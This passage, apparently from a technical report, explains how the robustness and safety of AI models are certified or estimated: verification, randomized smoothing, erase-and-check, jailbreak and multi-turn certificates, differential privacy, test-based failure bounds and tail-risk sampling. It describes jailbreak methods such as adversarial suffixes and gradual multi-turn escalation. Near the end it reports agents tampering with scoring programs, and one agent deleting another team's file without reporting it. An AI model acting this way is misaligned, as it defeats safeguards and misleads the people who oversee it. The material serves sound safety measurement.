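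Better methods may narrow this gap. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the progress on ACAS Xu shows how much faster verification can become in typical cases. Certificates based on random noise already work for larger image classifiers, though they hold only with a stated confidence. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a language model block by block. The proof would hold for the whole model if every possible output of one block fell within the verified input set of the next. The sets they can verify are still too small, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2.

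A faster verifier also cannot prove a property that the model lacks. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. Someone would have to train a more robust model before a verifier could prove that such replacements leave its predictions unchanged.

### The missing specification of harmful text

Proving a property requires a formal specification of it, which more computing power would not supply. Robustness is easy to specify because it requires only that the answer stay the same, whether or not it is right. The ACAS Xu properties depend on what the right answer is, but that can be defined in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has a formal specification of "harmful output" that covers all text.

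The competition's sentence classifiers show how hard it can be to specify even a narrow property of language. Some must recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and others deal with medical questions. The designers took a sentence and generated variants with misspellings, different words and new phrasing. A language model converted each variant into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around the results. The property to be proved is that the classifier correctly labels every point in the box.

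α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. But the box only approximates "every sentence with this meaning". It contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it, so a proof may miss a real failure. The language model that produces the numbers also lies outside the proof.

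Harm is harder to specify than sameness of meaning, because it depends on facts outside the text. "Your invoice has been paid" is misleading if the payment did not go through. A table of drug doses may help a nurse but endanger someone else. Answers that are harmless individually may together provide instructions for an attack. A formal specification would have to settle all such cases in advance, and to cover physical harm, it would also need a model of the physical world.

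Developers could train a second network to detect harmful text and try to prove that the language model never produces text that this network flags. Such a proof would certify only that the second network flags none of the model's outputs. Developers would still have to estimate the second network's error rate, as with a monitor that relies on a classifier.

Some properties of text have exact specifications, such as "never output a card number from this list". A program that checks the output for violations is usually far easier to build and verify than a proof about the model's weights. Proofs about weights are more useful in tasks such as collision avoidance, where the network must give the right answer and blocking a bad one is not enough.

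## Certificates obtained by adding noise

A verifier that analyses weights has to follow the calculation through every layer of a network, so it works poorly on large ones. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents the version that most later work builds on. To classify an invoice image, the owner makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, runs the fraud classifier on them all and takes the most common answer. The certificate applies to this combination of network and vote, which the paper calls the smoothed classifier, and not to the network alone.

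The noise at each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Suppose the network would answer "suspect" for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then also answers "suspect" for every image whose distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

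### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x. If a fraudster submits x + δ instead, the whole cloud moves by δ, but much of it still overlaps the old one. The proof bounds the number of "suspect" answers this move can remove.

The worst case is a network that separates "suspect" from "genuine" with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Measured along δ, the noise is a single bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the cloud lies on the "suspect" side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the share of "suspect" answers is

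Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where |δ| is the length of the move. This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the copies "suspect", and a move of 1.16 could bring the share down to 50%.

Any other network with the same p keeps at least as many "suspect" answers, so the proof does not depend on the network's size, structure or training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the method can therefore be used on any classifier without modification. The radius is the largest that p alone can justify, because a network with a flat boundary changes its answer just beyond it.

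For the owner of the payments assistant, a radius of 1.16 is small. It covers one pixel changing from white to black, a distance of 1, or 100 pixels each changing by 0.116, about 30 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. It does not cover two pixels changing from white to black, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. A speck of dust on the scanner can darken more than two pixels. A fraudster who adds a digit to turn €990 into €9,900 might blacken 200 pixels, a distance of about 14.

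### Estimating the majority's share

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so p has to come from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get the candidate answer.
3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share, and take this bound as p.
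4. If p is above one half, report the answer and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

To reach p = 0.99 at 99.9% confidence, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must agree. The resulting statistical certificate covers every image within the radius, but there is up to a one in 1,000 chance that unlucky noise made the radius too large. Someone who certifies 50,000 images this way should expect up to 50 wrong radii.

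This sample is more trustworthy than a sample of past invoices. The tester generates the noise from a known distribution, so nobody has to assume that future noise will resemble past noise. A fraudster also gains nothing by searching for the worst image within the radius, because the theorem already allows for it.

The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. If a million copies agreed, the radius would rise only to about 4.35σ. A network that answered "suspect" for every image would have an unlimited true radius, but the procedure would still certify only about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies.

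Certifying by adding noise is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network.

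Everyday use takes less computation because the system only has to take a vote, without computing a radius. With 100 copies, a vote took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. However, an attacker can cause an abstention, even inside the certified radius, by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The owner would need a rule for abstentions, such as sending the invoice to a person.

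### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues certified ResNet-50, a standard image network that the verifiers of 2019 could not handle. Their main difficulty was that ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so they trained theirs on noisy photographs. Later researchers instead placed a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the diffusion model and the classifier together form a single network.

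Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved this design in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. A diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and distorts the image, so they trained the classifier on the distortions that caused it the most error. Their diffusion model has 552 million parameters and their classifier has 87 million. The table compares the two systems' certified accuracy at each radius.

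| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 photographs, so each is uncertain by up to about ten points in either direction, but at most of the radii the improvement is too large to be chance. Larger radii require stronger noise, which hides more of the picture. In the 2019 results, accuracy on unchanged photographs was 67% with the noise used for a radius of 0.5 and 44% with the noise used for a radius of 3.

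### Changes to every pixel

Verifiers usually limit the change at each pixel, and smoothing covers such changes poorly in large images. If each of d values may change by ε, the Euclidean distance can reach ε√d, so a radius R guarantees protection only up to ε = R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points out. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about five brightness steps at every value. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it covers three-quarters of a step. Brightness in digital images changes in whole steps, so this certificate does not cover even the smallest change to all the values.

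Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that if the noise is independent at each pixel and has the same symmetric distribution, then for fixed σ and fixed vote shares, the certifiable change per pixel shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Their proof uses a network whose output depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. Brightening every pixel by ε raises the sum by εd, while the noise typically moves it by only σ√d, so the attack changes the sum more than the noise does once ε exceeds roughly σ/√d. Bell-curve noise comes within a constant factor of the best possible result for a broad family of distributions, and uniform noise does worse.

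One response is to increase σ. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution photograph remains recognisable under noise that would ruin a smaller version. This helps when the extra pixels repeat what is already visible, as in a large picture of a dog. On an invoice, the extra pixels may be needed to read the small print, which strong noise would hide.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes the Euclidean radius R itself as shrinking as 1/√d, which is misleading for fixed σ. The factor 1/√d in its formula multiplies the overall size of the noise, which grows as √d, so the two cancel. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* also describes a method that can certify a Euclidean radius growing with √d. The method measures the network's answers under a second noise distribution, which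 lets it avoid a limit that applies when only the vote shares under one distribution are known.

### Erasing added text

Numerical noise can't be added to words, so methods for text delete, hide or replace tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which erases tokens without using randomness, to defend a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Attackers can often get a harmful request past such a filter by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt and on versions of it with up to d tokens erased, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

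If the filter flags a request P and an attacker adds at most d tokens to it, one of the erased versions is exactly P, so the filter flags that version. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, this proof provides a full certificate, with no sampling or confidence level.

The perturbation set depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the added tokens all come at the end, a limit of 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If they may be scattered anywhere, the number of checks grows very quickly, and a 40-token prompt with up to ten additions requires about 1.2 billion.

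The method certifies the same share of harmful prompts as the filter flags before any attack. On a standard set of harmful requests, that share was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a classifier with about 66 million parameters trained for the task. These percentages are estimates for requests of that kind. A filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, so accuracy on safe prompts matters too. When the method erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

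The certificate applies to the filter's label, not the model's answer. If the filter does not recognise a harmful request in its plain form, the theorem gives no protection against that request.

### Changing words

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a language model's answers against word substitutions. The method makes 1,000 copies of a text, replaces some words in each with similar ones, discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes the model's most common answer. It was applied to GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published. At 95% confidence, the answer withstood an average of 1.58 changed words in film reviews, 3.51 in news items and 1.16 in mathematical word problems.

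These numbers apply to a shortened text, after a language model has removed the words it classifies as unimportant. An attacker changes the original text, and changing one word could lead the model to keep different words, which would change the shortened text in several places. The certificate does not cover the shortening step.

The proof also requires copies in which every word the attacker changed has been hidden to be identical before and after the attack. The method doesn't guarantee this, because it replaces hidden words with their synonyms. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the two words may have different synonyms, so the copies may differ.

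### A certificate against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random selection of the tokens in a user's message and record whether the model refuses or complies. They repeat this up to 100,000 times and take the majority decision. Their model is Llama-3-8B, which they trained further to handle partly hidden text. The perturbation set contains every message that differs from the original in at most R tokens. The developer's instructions stay visible, and the certificate assumes that the attacker cannot change them.

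Let ρ be the share of copies in which all R changed tokens are hidden. These copies are the same before and after the attack. The attack can affect only the remaining 1 − ρ, and at worst it switches all of them from one decision to the other. The majority's lead then falls by 2(1 − ρ), so the proof requires a lead larger than that. However, the theorem as printed requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, and the researchers' algorithm calculates the radius from this weaker condition.

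With 70% of the tokens visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. A model that complies whenever that token is visible would therefore reverse the majority, yet the reported median radius is eight tokens. The table compares the reported radii with the largest radius that the proof's condition allows, even with a unanimous vote. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%.

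| Tokens left visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius under the proof's condition | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

The loss of usefulness does not depend on the error, and correcting the error makes the trade-off worse. The system must hide more than half of the message to guarantee protection against even one changed token. At the setting with the largest radius, the model does little better on the exam than guessing.

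The defence may still work well in practice. With 70% of tokens visible, the success rate of GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result is an estimate for one attack and does not support the certificate.

### Conversations of several turns

An attacker can also spread a jailbreak over a conversation. If a model has a certified probability of 0.95 of staying safe at each turn, whatever happened before, the guarantee falls to about 0.60 over ten turns (0.95¹⁰) and 0.08 over 50. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to slow this decline in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They group conversations into clusters by topic and wording, bound the probability of staying safe within each cluster and when moving between clusters, and multiply these bounds along the worst path.

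Their perturbation set allows each message to differ from a reference message by at most five character edits, such as "lok" for "lock". For GPT-4o, whose size is also unpublished, they report a safety probability of at least 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten. For Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, the lower bounds are 0.36 over five turns, 0.13 over ten and 0.02 over 20. Even if these bounds are valid, they allow GPT-4o to fail in almost half of five-turn conversations.

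The validity of these certificates is doubtful. The calculation uses the probability that a conversation stays safely away from harmful territory under the worst permitted message, which the researchers estimate from 100 random samples per cluster. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in these samples, but the samples may never include the worst message. The clusters come from safe conversations, so they may also miss the kinds of conversation that an attack produces. The researchers use a list of keywords and refusal phrases to decide what counts as safe.

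Liu and colleagues also tried attacks that begin with innocent questions and gradually approach a harmful request. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials, above the bound of 0.55. But these attacks lie outside the perturbation set, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result is not evidence that the certificate extends to them.

### Why paraphrases escape

Suppose a filter reliably flags the sentence "Pay this invoice to our new account" in a supplier's email. A fraudster writes "Please settle the bill using the updated bank details" instead. The two sentences share no words, so the second is far outside a radius of one to four words or five character edits, and erasing tokens from it never produces the first.

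A larger radius would not solve this, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. If every word in a seven-word sentence may change, the perturbation set contains all seven-word sentences, including "Never pay anyone who emails new details". A useful filter must classify some of these sentences differently from the original, so it cannot have a certificate at that radius.

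Sampling can support a weaker claim. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies random changes in formatting and spelling that leave the meaning intact, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Its bounds hold with a stated confidence for changes drawn at random, but not for a change an attacker selects. The owner of the payments assistant could similarly ask a language model for 1,000 paraphrases and bound the filter's error rate on paraphrases from that source, but the bound would not apply to a fraudster's own wording.

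### Differential privacy

Randomized smoothing grew out of differential privacy, which uses noise to limit what a calculation reveals about any one record in its data. Cohen and colleagues note that an early version was called PixelDP. Smoothing uses noise to limit the effect of a small change to an image on the classifier's output, while private training uses it to limit the effect of one training record on the finished model.

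Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two sets of training data that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

ε limits how much one record can increase the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for results that break this limit. If both are zero, no record can affect the model, which is noninterference, but then the model cannot learn anything from its data.

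In ordinary training, the program computes an adjustment to the weights for each example and applies the average. In private training, it first scales down any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, then adds bell-curve noise to the total. The scaling limits how much one example can change the total, and the noise makes the totals with and without that example hard to tell apart. A further calculation adds up the privacy loss over all training steps.

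Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025. The guarantee applies to each training sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring the tiny δ, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a given sequence was in the training data by at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who initially put the probability at 50% could raise it to at most about 88%, and one who put it at 1% could raise it to at most about 7%.

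This is a full certificate because it covers every possible record and every method of attack, including those not yet invented. Google also prompted VaultGemma with the openings of training documents and detected no memorised continuations, but that test could cover only a sample of documents and prompts. The proof depends on correct code and properly random noise. A mistake in either would be hard to find by examining the finished model, because the guarantee is a comparison between the models that training could have produced from different data.

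The price was again usefulness. Google found VaultGemma roughly as capable as ordinary models of similar size from about five years earlier.

What counts as one record matters as much as ε. Suppose the company trains a model on its invoices with ε = 2 for each invoice, and one supplier has sent ten. The guarantee for that supplier as a whole has ε = 20, which offers almost no protection because e²⁰ is about 485 million. Likewise, a fact that appears in many records can end up in the model, however strongly each record is protected. The guarantee covers only training data. If the assistant reads a confidential invoice while it works, differential privacy does not stop it from quoting the invoice in its next email.

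## Failure rates estimated from tests

None of the methods described so far can certify that the payments assistant does not mislead its user, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as misleading. The owner can still measure how often people judge its answers to be misleading. Auditors draw a random sample of the questions staff ask, compare the assistant's answers with the company's records, and mark each answer as misleading or acceptable. The share marked misleading is an estimate of the assistant's failure probability on the kind of questions staff ask.

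### What a clean record allows

Suppose the auditors check n answers and find nothing wrong. If the true failure probability is p and the answers are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors rule out every p that would make a clean record less likely than some small α, such as 5%. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the bound is

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

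If none of n independent tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence level 1 − α is close to ln(1/α)/n for large n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests with no misleading answers, an assistant may still mislead its user in up to about 0.1% of answers. One misleading answer among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and three would raise it to about 0.26%.

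The auditors have to fix the number of tests in advance and count all of them. An assistant that misleads in one answer out of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. But a team that discards each failed batch and starts again has a 64% chance of getting a batch with no failures within 20 tries. And if the auditors notice only half of the misleading answers, an assistant that misleads in two answers out of 1,000 has the same 5% chance of passing a single batch.

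Even a very low bound can allow many failures when a system has many users. It takes about 3 million tests with no failures to show that a failure probability is at most one in a million. A service with a billion uses a day could meet that bound and still fail 1,000 times a day.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Aviation engineers have faced this problem too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long by the formula above,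 with no failures during the test.

Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from the faults they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and found that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

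They allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a test takes time R, the system receives K inputs per hour, the mission lasts t hours and the permitted failure probability is P, the expected test time is about

R × K × t / P.

The table gives the result for P = 10⁻⁹, t = 10 hours and a tenth of a second per test.

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
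|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli thought this exception would seldom help, because systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, and engineers can do little to reduce that rate.

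### Testing language models in bulk

Language models are much easier to test in bulk than flight computers. A developer can run 10,000 copies at once, and if each answer takes ten seconds, the copies produce 3 million answers in 50 minutes. The benefit depends on how heavily people use the system.

Suppose the owner of the payments assistant will accept a one in 1,000 chance of any misleading answer in a day. If the assistant answers 100 questions a day, each answer can have at most a one in 100,000 chance of being misleading, and showing this takes about 300,000 tests without a misleading answer. Running that many tests is easy, so the assistant seems to fit the exception. A public chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would need a chance of at most one in a trillion per answer to meet the same standard, and showing that would take about 3 trillion such tests.

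In both cases, however, the tests require as many questions as users ask in 3,000 days, or about eight years, and the owner does not have that many real questions. A language model could write artificial ones, but the bound would then apply to the model's questions, and the staff may ask different ones.

Someone also has to judge every answer, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than running the program. At a minute each, judging 300,000 answers would take one auditor about two and a half years of work. A language model could judge them faster, but its errors would limit what the tests can show.

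In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether engineers could demonstrate such low failure rates by combining tests with other evidence, such as redundant components and good engineering practice. They concluded that the combination would still fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they observed that cheap computing had made far longer tests possible, so the doubt was now about the software that runs the tests and the procedure that decides whether each answer is correct.

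Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault in the auditors' software marks every answer as acceptable. A longer clean record does not reduce that 1%, because the faulty software would produce the same record. The auditors would learn more by inserting a few known misleading answers and checking whether the software flags them.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than direct evidence of a low failure rate. The owner can reasonably hope that the payment monitor has no faults, since it applies one short rule. That hope isn't reasonable for a language model, so the owner needs a figure for how often the model fails.

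They deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though others have cited them for limits such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

### Rare answers to ordinary prompts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so testers who try each prompt once can miss behaviour that appears only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose tokens partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

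So each prompt has its own failure probability. Three recent methods are meant to estimate very small failure probabilities, or to predict how high these probabilities get across many prompts, without testing at the scale of real use.

**Extrapolation.** Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst prompt in a large set from a much smaller one. Hydrologists use similar statistics to estimate the height of a flood that occurs once in 1,000 years from a century of records. The method has four steps:

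1. Estimate the failure probability pᵢ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln pᵢ), which rises with pᵢ.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. In many cases the points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest score represents the top 0.1%, and the line gives a forecast for the top 0.001%, which a set of 100,000 prompts would be expected to contain.

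In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time.

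Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this can be calculated directly from the model's output probabilities. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption. The forecasts also have no margin of error, and each depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a quite different result.

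**Importance sampling.** Angell and colleagues sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the average difference while it writes, which makes unsafe answers more likely. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it, the estimate from k answers is

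(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the assistant's answers falsely reports that an invoice has been paid, compared with one in ten of the altered version's answers. Each false report from the altered version then counts as 0.001 of a failure, because the altered version makes them 1,000 times as often. About 50 of its 500 answers would be false, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original assistant's rate. If the auditors tested 500 answers from the original assistant instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no false reports.

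In the experiments, this method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for two faults closer to misleading a user, which were telling users what they want to hear and making up facts. The researchers tested these with only 20 leading questions per fault and two models, and used another language model to judge the answers.

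The method needs access to the model's weights, so the owner of an assistant built on a commercial model could not use it. The estimate will also usually be too low if the original model has a kind of harmful answer that the altered one rarely produces, because most samples will miss it.

A precise estimate of the failure rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request that were not designed to bypass the tested models' safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. However, they could predict the worst cases among 70% of the paraphrases fairly well from risk estimates for the other 30%.

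**Estimates without access to the weights.** Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and answers. They studied answers that run on for 20,000 tokens or more and answers that repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste money and computing. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Give the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers.
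2. Make small changes to those prompts to get a new set of 1,000 whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest one kept.
3. Again keep the top tenth, and repeat until many answers reach the target length.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and direct sampling with the same number would be expected to find about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

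The researchers compared their method with direct sampling in four cases and ran it five times in each. In all four cases, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

The prompts are also unlike anything a user would write. A formula turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using a small language model's vocabulary. Switching to another small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in use.

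### Proved lower bounds on harm

The three methods give estimates, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* shows that a search can prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer, so the total probability of harm is at least the sum of the probabilities of the different harmful answers found. The bound needs no confidence level and holds for any search method.

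The search can often stop early because the paper defines harm as a safety property. If the beginning of an answer is harmful, so is every continuation, and the search can add all their probabilities at once.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least about four in ten million. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from zero to 5.2%. The proof establishes that the model can give a harmful answer, but the true probability could be 100,000 times higher than the lower bound.

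An upper bound would be more useful for safety, but the same kind of search cannot prove a low upper bound for long answers. To prove that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, the search would have to find harmless answers with a combined probability of at least 99.9999%. It cannot count all answers with a harmless beginning as harmless, because the next sentence may be harmful.

Suppose a model writes 100 words and chooses each from two options, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its most likely answer has a probability of about one in 38,000, and a search would have to check more than 10²⁴ answers to cover 99.9999% of the total probability. Real models choose each token from tens of thousands of options. Testers therefore go back to sampling for an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound holds only with a stated confidence.

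### Many attempts at a long task

What an agent achieves over many attempts may matter more than any single answer. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalyses a published test of whether a model could complete a four-milestone task. The testers started the model ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and it failed all 40 times. The paper calculates how many attempts the model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

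At 97.5% confidence, the worst case to consider is four equally hard milestones, each with a success probability of 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or about 8.8%. The answer then depends on what a failure erases:

- If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Any particular series of four attempts succeeds with a probability of about six in 100,000. Among B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a series could begin, so the total probability stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
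- If the model keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. The probability is about 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with 11, so the same record certifies only ten.

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if each failure erases all progress, but multiplies it by about 16 if the model keeps its progress. Many real agents are closer to the second case because they save files and notes. The same is true of a fraudster who gets a false supplier onto the payments assistant's list and can then try one invoice after another.

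Both results assume that the agent's success rates from prepared states are at least as high as they would be at the same point in a real campaign, whatever has happened before. This assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, finds a route around a milestone, or makes attempts that share a hidden cause. For example, suppose all four milestones require a single skill, and there is a 5% chance that the agent has it. The agent would then succeed at every milestone or at none, so its chance of completing the task would be 5%, not the 0.0006% found by multiplying four separate 5% chances.

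### Conformal prediction

The owner may also want a rule for handling the next answer, such as when to have a person check it. Conformal prediction can set such a rule, with a known error rate, for any model.

Suppose a classifier gives each of the assistant's answers a suspicion score. The auditors collect 99 answers they know to be misleading, then have a person check every new answer that scores at least as high as the fifth lowest of the 99. If the next misleading answer comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The rule misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a probability of at most 5%. This bound holds even if the classifier is poor, though the person then has to check many harmless answers.

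The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 answers is equally likely. A fraudster who tries different wordings until one escapes the check breaks this assumption, and an update to the assistant may break it too. The auditors can also break it, because their 99 answers are only the ones they recognised as misleading. Subtler misleading answers may get lower scores and escape the check far more often.

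The 5% is also an average over all sets of 99 answers that the auditors might have collected. About one set in ten gives a rule that misses more than 8%. More examples would narrow this spread.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a related use of the method, which predicts a minimum number of answers a model will give before its first unsafe one.

### Measured rates of cheating

Developers and customers already use test statistics to compare models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) states that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five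 times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

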